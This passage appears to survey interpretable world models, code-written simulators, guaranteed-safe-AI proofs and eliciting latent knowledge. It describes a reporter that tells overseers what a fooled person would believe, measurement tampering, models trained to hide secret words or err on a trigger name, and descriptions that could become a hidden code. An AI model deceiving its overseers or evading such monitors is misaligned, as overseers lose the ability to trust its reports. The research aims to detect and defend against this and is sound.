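Video models trained on a much wider range of scenes also contain readable physical quantities. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 on simple videos of a rolling ball in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026). They could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. A conventional physics program would store the ball's velocity as two numbers and calculate both speed and direction from them.

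Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions, so changing it required many coordinated adjustments. The models had a largely separate representation of whether an event was physically possible, although one might expect that representation to depend on the ball's direction.

Brodjian and colleagues point out that the researchers checked their edits of direction with a separate probe, not with a predicted frame. A probe's output alone doesn't show that the prediction changed. In Rayworld, a probe could indicate a new position while the predicted disc stayed where it was. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses directions derived from probes to intervene in VideoMAE. The intervention changes whether the model classifies a video as physically plausible, which is different from changing what happens next.

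### Edits that last for several steps

A recurrent network is a more promising place for a lasting edit, because it carries its state forward instead of rereading the history. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained one with 192 activations on two objects that can collide. They then changed an object's velocity by altering the activations once:

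z* = z + Uc

U contains four directions in the activations, and c gives the distance to move along each. A simple formula calculates c from the current physical state and the requested change. The network then continued on its own for 12 steps, and its path was close enough to the simulator's path with the new velocity to pass the researchers' tests.

The change soon spread to the rest of the activations, so the four directions are better understood as a place to make an edit than as the network's whole state. Position edits failed the tests of whether only the requested property had changed. Liu and Chen had also trained the network on examples of altered velocities, which probably made velocity edits easier, an advantage that Brodjian and colleagues' inverse map did not have.

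In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of edits in three visual world models, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, each trained on three tasks. They let a model predict a few frames, which introduced errors, then made a single correction and watched the next eight frames. For the strongest correction, they ran the model on the real image and copied the resulting activations into the faulty prediction. This improved later frames in all nine combinations of model and task.

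The improvement often faded. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the correction raised STORM's accuracy in drawing the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight frames later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction.

A user normally doesn't have the activations from the real image, so Yao and colleagues also tested ten methods that compute a correction without them. Most had little effect, and in 25 of 90 cases a method that had helped on the examples used to tune it made results worse on new ones. The corrections were sometimes too small and sometimes in the wrong direction.

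The researchers also traced how corrections persisted from one frame to the next. In DIAMOND, the newest generated image carried most of the lasting effect. In DreamerV3, the recurrent memory carried it, and resetting that memory removed the effect. STORM used both the latest prediction and its stored history, so resetting either one only weakened the correction.

Most of the methods had learned to repair only the current frame. When Yao and colleagues instead trained one of them to improve the next four frames, its average benefit over eight frames rose from 0.32 to 3.24 percentage points for DIAMOND on the pole task. The same change worsened the results in four of the nine combinations, including DIAMOND on CoinRun.

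## Simulators whose rules can be read, as programs or equations

Brodjian and colleagues could move a disc in Rayworld without learning what rule the network uses to predict its motion. Other researchers get a readable rule by having a language model write the simulator as a program, which then runs without the language model. Li and colleagues point out in their survey of text world models that running a program gives exactly reproducible results, and that people can inspect and check the program separately from the model that wrote it.

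### Opening the fridge

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TESS*, used this approach to plan household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome. It stores an apartment as a list of objects with their states and a list of relations between them, such as a mug being inside a cabinet. GPT-4.1 wrote two Python functions for each type of action. The precondition function checks whether the action is possible, and the effect function makes the change. A simplified pair for opening things might look like this:

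```python
def can_open(states, relations, thing):
    return ("CAN_OPEN" in states[thing]
            and "CLOSED" in states[thing]
            and ("close_to", "agent", thing) in relations)

def open_thing(states, relations, thing):
    states[thing].remove("CLOSED")
    states[thing].add("OPEN")
    return states, relations
```

If `thing` is the fridge, the first function checks that the fridge can be opened, is closed, and is next to the agent. The second function replaces "closed" with "open". The same code works for a cabinet.

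Suppose the agent has a mug in one hand and a plate in the other. According to these functions, it can open the fridge, but in VirtualHome the attempt fails because it has no free hand. Someone comparing the two runs would see that they first differ at the opening step and would therefore read `can_open`. All three of its conditions are true, so one must be missing. The correction takes two lines:

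```python
def can_open(states, relations, thing):
    held = [r for r in relations if r[:2] == ("holding", "agent")]
    return (len(held) < 2
            and "CAN_OPEN" in states[thing]
            and "CLOSED" in states[thing]
            and ("close_to", "agent", thing) in relations)
```

A planner using the corrected version would have the agent open the fridge before picking up the second object. The correction applies to every fridge and cabinet in every apartment, but not to switching on a lamp, which has its own function and needs the same condition.

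GPT-4.1 made this mistake in the real system, although its instructions mentioned that the agent has two arms and can hold at most two objects. Xu and colleagues read the functions and found that most cases were right but some conditions were missing. The functions also let the agent open a running dishwasher and switch on an unplugged device.

### Planning with the functions

TESS first turns a request into conditions that a program can check. A request to clean two plates and put them on the coffee table becomes four conditions, two for each plate. The agent explores the apartment until it has found everything the conditions mention. Then it tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, always extending the partial plan with the lowest value of

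f = number of actions so far + 3 × number of conditions not yet met

The functions also help keep this search small. At the first step, an average of 175,800 actions were conceivable, but only 83 involved the relevant objects, and only four of those passed their precondition functions. A language model then reduced the four to two.

TESS completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks in VirtualHome, compared with 55.2% for ReAct, a method in which a language model reasons and acts one step at a time. On a set of tasks that tended to involve more objects, TESS completed 71.4% and ReAct 21.7%. In ALFWorld, TESS completed 98.5% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 91.8% for the best of the other methods.

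These results don't show that written rules simulate a house better than a neural network does, because the other methods also lacked TESS's search. Xu and colleagues decided against using a language model as the simulator because a scene contains 437 objects on average, and reading and rewriting the whole state at every step would have taken a great deal of computation. They thought the advantages of rules were evident enough without the comparison. That is reasonable for computation, but it doesn't establish which simulator would have been more accurate.

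They did measure how much the faulty functions mattered, by replacing parts of the system with perfect versions.

| Conditions | Simulator | Limit on states searched | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by a language model | written by a language model | 500 | 80.0% |
| correct | written by a language model | 500 | 82.0% |
| correct | correct | 500 | 92.5% |
| correct | correct | none | 100% |

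Errors in the simulator caused about five times as many tasks to fail as errors in translating the request. A few missing conditions can make many tasks fail when a planner relies on the same simulator for all of them.

### Proposing a program and proving it wrong

TESS used its functions without first comparing them with what happened in the house, which Xu and colleagues plan to add. An earlier system had already made such comparisons the basis of learning. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, required a program T̂ to reproduce every step the agent had recorded:

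T̂(s, a) = s′ for every recorded state s, action a and next state s′

GPT-4 receives some of these steps and writes a program. A computer runs the program on all the steps and returns the ones the program got wrong, and GPT-4 tries to fix the code. This repeats until the program gets every step right or the agent has new experience to explain.

In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder wrote a working simulator from its first 50 actions, for about $15 in language model fees. The program also worked on levels with more boxes. Systems that learned neural networks from scratch needed more than a million steps to solve levels with two boxes. Much of WorldCoder's advantage must come from GPT-4's prior knowledge of Sokoban. To test whether WorldCoder relied only on that knowledge, the researchers added a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks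 them, and WorldCoder learned that rule too.

WorldCoder also has a second requirement, which is that the program must contain some way to reach the goal. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never earned a reward, the program may include an invented reward for touching the key. This gives the agent something to try. Under idealised conditions, including a perfect planner, the researchers prove that the agent reaches its goal within

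D × (K + 1)

actions. D is the largest number of actions needed to get from one state to another, and K is the largest number of observations that could each expose a different mistake. The method is a sensible way to explore, but it complicates an audit. A person reading the code can see that touching the key earns a reward, but not that the program made this up.

A program can also fit every recorded step by memorising them. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, therefore accept a correction only if it improves predictions on recordings set aside for this purpose. Their programs simulate text worlds, so each keeps a belief ŝ about the hidden state and updates it in two steps:

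predict: s̃ = f(ŝ, a)

correct: ŝ = g(s̃, o)

Here o is the text that the environment returns. When the agent opens a drawer, f might predict an apple inside, and g removes the apple if o describes an empty drawer. One maze program lost track of the visible walls whenever a wall blocked a move, and the repair changed only the code for that case.

PatchWorld provides the most direct comparison with neural simulators. An agent used a simulator to look one step ahead before choosing each action. With PatchWorld's programs as the simulator, the agent succeeded in 76.4% of tasks, averaged over seven environments, which matched or exceeded the results with a language model as the simulator. The programs didn't call a language model while running. Because the agent looked only one step ahead, the comparison doesn't test long rollouts.

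Bai and colleagues also built a version that stores exact wording from the recordings. It predicted the environment's text more accurately, but agents using it made worse decisions. Choosing between two actions depends on how their outcomes differ, and a simulator can get most of the text right while missing that difference.

If a world's rules already exist in writing, a language model can start from them. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues had a model translate the written rules of games into Python, which a conventional search program then used to plan moves. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) used a tree search to decide which version of a program to improve next. Repeatedly writing and fixing simulators can require a lot of resources, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes.

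### Hundreds of small programs

WorldCoder's approach of writing one program for the whole world worked poorly in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and included bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World instead has a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. One program might make the player die on touching a skull, and another might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 when the player presses left on a platform.

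The system combines their predictions by multiplying them:

P(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Each p is the probability that one program assigns to the value, and each θ is a weight learned from recorded play. Suppose the player's next velocity must be −2 or 0. A good program gives −2 a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 2, while a faulty one gives it 0.1 and has a weight of 0.5. The products are 0.9² × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 0.256 for −2 and 0.1² × 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.009 for 0. Dividing each by their sum gives −2 a combined probability of about 96%. The method deletes programs whose weights fall below a threshold, so nobody has to find and fix every bad one.

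After a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, PoE-World correctly predicted all the moving objects in 31% of randomly chosen frames from Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. PoE-World's planner reached the key in five of nine attempts. PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network to choose actions, never scored in this game, even after 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average. PPO lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million.

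These scores can't show which kind of simulator is better, because PPO doesn't learn a simulator and the researchers didn't test any neural world model. PoE-World also started from a list of objects and their positions. For each game, the researchers had to manually adjust the software that extracts this list, so they tried only two games.

### Older on the left, newer on the right

All these programs simulate worlds with physical or game rules. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations*, Olivier and Bouraoui (2025) tried to extend explicit execution to more abstract language. Their system, Embodied-LM, uses image schemas, which are simple patterns from bodily experience, such as a path or a container. For example, the phrase "being in trouble" treats trouble as a container.

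In one puzzle, an antique car show has five vehicles. The limousine is older than the truck and newer than the sedan, the sedan is newer than the motorcycle, and the station wagon is the oldest. GPT-4 turns each vehicle into a point on a line and each comparison into a position:

- left(limousine, truck)
- right(limousine, sedan)
- right(sedan, motorcycle)
- leftmost(station wagon)

A conventional solver then finds every arrangement that satisfies these statements. Only one does, with the station wagon first and the motorcycle second, so the motorcycle is the second-oldest. If several arrangements are possible, the solver accepts only answers that hold in all of them.

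Embodied-LM solved 91% of such puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-4 alone and 75% for GPT-4 with written reasoning. SymbCoT, another method, reached 93%. Some of the errors were easy to diagnose from the code. GPT-4 would put the newest object at the left end but then write the other comparisons as if newer meant further right. Someone who saw only the wrong answer could not have told this mistake from a failure of logic.

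It is less clear that GPT-4 found the schemas by itself. Its instructions for these puzzles included an example with five vehicles on a timeline. The researchers also used containers to solve a puzzle about who lives in which house, but the instructions included a worked translation of one of the puzzle's clues.

The system also doesn't represent time or force, so it can arrange cars by age but can't simulate a government that stumbles. In *Grounding Agent Reasoning in Image Schemas* (2025), Olivier and Bouraoui propose adding both, along with default rules, such as one that keeps things as they are unless something changes them. One of their formulas for gravity makes every object move down unless it is on something. Such a default could represent a policy that continues until something interrupts it, much as KARMA did with Petri nets. Olivier and Bouraoui have not yet built a working system.

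### Equations from a neural network

A program needs objects and named properties to work on, which a stream of measurements doesn't provide. Schmidt and colleagues designed world2vec to learn its own variables, and one version also learns their rule of motion as an equation. A neural network turns the observations into a short list of numbers z, and the rate at which they change is

dz/dt = Ξ θ(z)

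θ(z) is a fixed list of simple terms. For two variables and powers up to two, it contains 1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂ and z₂². Ξ is a table of learned coefficients. Training penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, so that each equation has only a few terms left for a person to read.

The researchers tested this on 71 chaotic systems, each disguised by passing its variables through a random neural network. Over 50 steps, the equations' predictions were about as accurate as an ordinary network's. Using equations therefore doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, at least in systems like these.

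The equation can be as ambiguous as the Neural Process Network's matrices, because the learned variables can be mixtures of the real ones. Take a weight on a spring, with position x and velocity y, in suitable units:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x

If the network instead learns u = x + y and v = y, the same motion becomes

du/dt = −u + 2v, dv/dt = −u + v

Both pairs are correct, but only the first makes it obvious that y is the velocity. For their printed example, Schmidt and colleagues chose a system whose equations were especially similar across training runs. They converted the learned variables back using the true states, which a scientist studying an unknown system would not have, and removed small coefficients.

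The equation version has no actions, so it shows how a system moves when left alone. The version used for control has an ordinary neural network as its transition function, so it has no short equation to read. Over one second, its predictions of its own activations scored 98%, compared with 52% for DreamerV3. Working from images, it controlled a pendulum and a robot arm well but failed to balance a pole on a cart.

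### Proofs about a world written down

David Dalrymple and colleagues make the safety case for auditable simulators in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Tests can cover only some of the situations an AI system may face. The paper therefore proposes to prove that a system is safe, which takes three things. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee might be a limit on the probability of harm:

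P(harm | system, world model) ≤ ε

Such a proof covers every situation in the model, including ones that nobody thought to test. But it applies only to the model, so people still have to judge whether the model is close enough to reality. They can judge this much better if they can read the model's assumptions. Good predictions aren't enough to settle it, since the taxi models predicted legal turns almost perfectly and still navigated badly after detours.

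TESS's missing rules show how such a proof could mislead. Suppose a household robot must never flood the kitchen, and its world model has no rule about water escaping from a running dishwasher. A verifier could correctly prove that the robot never floods the modelled kitchen, even though it could flood the real one. An engineer reading the function for opening things might notice, as Xu and colleagues did, that it never checks whether a machine is running. But a missing line is easier to overlook than a wrong one, and comparing the program with recordings reveals the gap only if they include someone opening a running dishwasher.

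A world model can include uncertainty to allow for what its builders don't know. PoE-World does this to some extent, though unintentionally, because its predictions tend to include more possible futures than the game really has. For a safety proof, including too many futures is better than including too few, because ruling out harm in all of them also rules it out in the real one. Excluding futures can help planning, however. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues added constraints that excluded impossible scenes, the planner's successes in Montezuma's Revenge rose from two in nine attempts to five. But a wrong constraint could exclude an accident that a verifier should consider.

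Long programs are also hard to inspect. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. The shorter model is much easier to read, but it wrongly lets the player fly. Reading one of PoE-World's small programs isn't enough to work out the model's prediction, which depends on the weights of all the programs that apply. I doubt anyone could audit a model of a city by reading it line by line.

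Besides reading a program, auditors can run it from any state and use software tools to search for a sequence of actions that breaks a rule. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest using such tools for a different purpose, to decide what an agent should explore next. The tools work best on programs with clear, discrete rules, though the search can take too long, as with KARMA's Petri nets.

Even a perfect program usually depends on neural networks for its input or output. If the object detector missed a skull, PoE-World would apply its rules correctly but to a scene without the skull. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules of a visual world as code and a video model draws the result, so the picture could show something that the code doesn't contain.

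Translating language into code causes the same trouble. TESS translated 96% of requests correctly, but it mistranslated a request to move a bag "so it sits on" a shoe rack. The language model chose the relation for a person sitting down, which can't apply to a bag, instead of the one for an object resting on something. Anyone who reads the translated condition can spot this mistake. Other mistakes would look sensible in code, and if one got into a safety specification, the verifier would prove the wrong property.

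## The diamond vault, and whether a readout reports what the simulator predicts

In Othello and Rayworld, researchers could compare what they read from a network with the true state of the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how people could get a truthful answer from a network when they can't check the answer themselves.

### A camera that thieves can deceive

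In the thought experiment, a vault has a camera and many machines for stopping thieves. The machines are too complicated for people to operate, so a computer program chooses the actions. It uses a neural network, the predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the program searches for actions predicted to produce one.

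A video of a diamond on its pedestal looks good. But it can result from a plan that keeps thieves out, or from one that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera an old recording. The owner therefore wants to ask whether the diamond is really there. The argument that this is difficult has five steps:

1. The predictor is accurate even for plans that people can't follow.
2. To predict what a deceived camera will show, it must somehow take the deception into account, so its activations contain information about it.
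3. Developers can train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses these activations to answer questions in words.
4. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand.
5. A reporter can match all of those answers and still be wrong about situations that people don't understand.

Even a perfect predictor of the camera's video can sometimes ignore whether the diamond was stolen. Suppose a thief has hacked the camera so that it plays an old recording forever. The predictor has to account for the hack, or it would predict a video of the theft. But the video is the same whether the thief then takes the diamond or leaves it. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but in their clear cases of it, taking the fact into account affects how well the network predicts. For example, if the thief instead fools the camera with a painted screen, the theft matters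 to the prediction, because the screen may later tear and the camera would then show an empty pedestal.

### The translator and the imitator

Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator, called the imitator here, works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If z stands for the predictor's activations,

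translator(z) = whether the diamond is there, according to z

imitator(z) = whether a person would think so after watching the video predicted from z

Here are their answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets in | diamond on its pedestal | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | empty pedestal | no | no |
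| A thief hides the theft behind a crooked photograph | the edges of a photograph | no | no |
| A thief hides the theft with a perfect recording | diamond on its pedestal | no | yes |

People can correctly label three of the four cases, all but the perfect recording. Both reporters match those three labels, so training on them doesn't favor the translator. If somebody also labels the perfect recording after watching the video, they will label it "yes", and the imitator will match all four labels while the translator matches only three.

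Such errors may be rare among ordinary plans, but the program searches for plans that get approved. An imitator approves any plan that would fool people, and a powerful enough search may find one.

### A predictor without a diamond

Translation itself may also be hard. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor might instead record what is at each point in space. A translator could then check every point inside the vault and answer "yes" if the diamond is at one of them. If the predictor recorded only atoms, the translator would also have to recognise a diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms.

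Christiano and colleagues worry more about networks whose concepts don't match any that people would recognise. They use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding how a network's concepts correspond to people's. The Rayworld network is a mild example of the difficulty, since it predicted two moving discs apparently without computing where they were.

### Better answers for training

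One remedy is to get correct labels for harder cases. A person could plan a theft that would fool other people, then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could find, and the planner exploits number 9. If somebody watching the video thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, an imitator of this watcher gives the wrong answer. Training on the correct labels could then produce an imitator of a better watcher, who checks all 100, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

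AI assistants might teach people the physics, if people could trust them. But this could take much more computation than training the predictor did. For instance, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take far less computation than training one that can explain why it folds that way. People could also try to adopt the predictor's own model of the world and use it to label cases, but this could fail if the model contains nothing they recognise as a diamond.

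### Penalties for the imitator

Developers could also make training favour the translator when both reporters give the same answers. For example, training could minimise

errors + λ × size of the reporter

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An imitator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only the meanings of the words in the question. But the translator's size can grow with the predictor, and the imitator's need not. Suppose the imitator always needs a million weights, while the translator needs 200,000 for a small predictor and five million for a large one. The penalty then favours the translator for the small predictor and the imitator for the large one.

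Penalising computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the imitator has to infer from the video what a person would believe. The penalty favours the translator only if the training cases make that inference hard enough, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that somebody might find such cases.

The predictor may compute the theft before it computes the video, so developers could penalise reporters for using results that it computes late. A careful thief defeats this penalty by hacking the camera first and taking the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has computed the hack, a reporter can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it.

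In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the thought experiment, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* give counterexamples to all the main types of proposal.

One proposal is to penalize a readout when its answers jump suddenly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing the diamond ten times, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that, so that the tenth time it goes up between two camera frames. An imitator reports the diamond missing the first nine times and safe the tenth, although almost nothing in the vault has changed, so the penalty would count against it. But if the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, inserting a "not" changes its activations only slightly while greatly changing the world it describes. The translator's answers would then jump suddenly too.

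Another proposal, similar to the Othello edits, is to change the predictor's activations until the reporter's answer switches from "yes" to "no". Researchers would then rerun the later computation and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. An imitator could pass this test by treating some small, otherwise meaningless change as a signal to answer as a person would if the diamond were gone.

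Each of these counterexamples only has to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons. A method that fails this demanding standard might still work on every network anyone actually trains. In 2021 Christiano estimated the chance that a method could meet the standard at about 50%.

### Questions with known answers

Experiments need cases in which the researchers know the truth but the model's output doesn't reveal it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a truth direction in activations without using any labels. They required a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values, which for probabilities means

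P(statement) + P(negation) = 1

Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method beat the models' own answers by 4% on average. The consistency requirement isn't enough for the vault. A person fooled by the recording believes that the diamond is there and that "the diamond is gone" is false, so the imitator's answers are just as consistent.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. They measured how reliably a probe ranked true answers above false ones. The best probes closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probes' training data. This is encouraging because the harder questions stand in for cases that people can't label. But the models still answered correctly when Bob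 was absent, so they clearly had the truth available in human terms, and nobody can be sure that the vault's simulator does.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) deals only with detecting manipulated sensors. It suggests that this may be notably easier than extracting arbitrary knowledge, because real and faked results may differ in structure. For example, a camera and a scale normally agree because both respond to the diamond, but after tampering they agree only because somebody has manipulated both.

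Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, label each training example with a description of its judge, then ask the trained model to answer for an ideal judge. In one experiment, a model had to decide whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. The label gave the judge's suggestibility, s. Wrongly agreeing with the user earned s points, and correctly disagreeing earned 1. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used 0. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels, but it learned to use the label in only six of nine training runs.

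The step to an ideal judge was smaller than it sounds, because disagreement already earned more whenever s was below 1. The Alignment Research Center had discussed a similar idea and objected that a model might learn how judges of various abilities answer, then answer incorrectly when asked about a judge better than any who could have produced the training data.

### Activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholders in the prompt and add a list of activations v to the oracle's own activations h at each one:

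h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

This scales v to the size of h. Training used about a million examples, such as questions about a model's instructions and exercises in predicting nearby text. The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On a test with encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool scored 52%.

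The oracle is much like the vault's reporter. Researchers trained it on questions whose answers they already knew, and its usefulness depends on how well it answers other questions.

A correct answer may not have come from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama, the better method and a copy of the model that received only the text both got 64% right on average. With Ministral, the text-only copy did better, at 68% against 61%.

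The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. Neither method could read any of these facts from its activations. The failure may be partly due to the activations, since a simple probe got only 18% to 38% right in an easier version. The reverse test, in which only the reading model had learned the biographies, is more worrying. The reading model still gave the biographies' answers 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But a reading model can evidently also report what it learned in its own training, rather than what the predictor represents or a human observer believes.

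Training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it worse at reading that model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested oracles on models that hint at a secret word. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had a secret, named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. Probes could still read the word inside the oracles that failed to name it.

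### Checking a description by reversing it

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model writes a description d of the activations h. Another, the reconstructor R, tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error, and the researchers report

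share explained = 1 − average |h − R(d)|² / average |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the end of that line the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something that affected the output.

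The Alignment Research Center considered almost the same training signal in 2022, when contestants proposed rewarding a reporter if another network could guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The objection was that the answers could become a code. Suppose the reporter says "the guard is asleep" whenever thieves have hacked the camera. The other network can learn what this phrase stands for and recover the activations perfectly, even if the guard is awake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a description can identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

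Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the descriptions don't depend much on exact wording. However, these tests wouldn't expose a false statement about a sleeping guard, because it would support reconstruction just as well in French.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

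The descriptions contained many false claims about the text Claude was processing, and training didn't make such claims less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to detect whether Claude suspected it was being tested. The measure changed as expected when they made the tests more or less realistic, but they had no independent way to check what Claude believed.

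Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence that descriptions can add something beyond the original text. Qwen3-8B, a small model, identified a writer's native language, a blogger's age and a book's historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so this test would reveal little about a stronger model.

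They reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true statements and penalising false ones at the end of training. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward has the same gap as the vault's labels, because a judge can only score claims it can verify. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead changed what the reconstructor predicts, from a single activation to the range of activations that fit a description. This limited the growth of unsupported claims during training.

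In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about mathematical reasoning and historical period. This fits the objection that recovering activations and explaining them are different goals.

The descriptions also gave limited help in determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and more training didn't help. The answer depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite earlier work in which several methods for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour.

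### A mapping that fits any network

Interventions provide stronger evidence than descriptions, but that evidence depends on how researchers map activations to concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that use a reversible map φ to convert activations into new numbers, some of which are supposed to represent a variable in an algorithm. Researchers run the network on two texts, replace those numbers in the first run with the ones from the second, and convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. They train φ to make the output change this way as often as possible.

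In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and picks the other person. With a linear φ, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. With an eight-layer neural network as φ, the match was almost perfect at every stage of training, even when the model had random weights and couldn't do the task.

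The researchers also prove that an unrestricted φ can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer can lead to every possible output. φ can then recognise the input, do the algorithm's work itself, and choose activations that produce the required answer. In the vault, such a φ could make a predictor with no record of the diamond appear to have a variable for it.

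The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the map may be so specific to known inputs that nobody could learn it from a limited number of examples. But in the mango experiment the learned maps also worked on new examples, so the problem also arises in practice. Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the problem, but could miss information that a network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights is still a useful check, because a match there must come mostly from the map.
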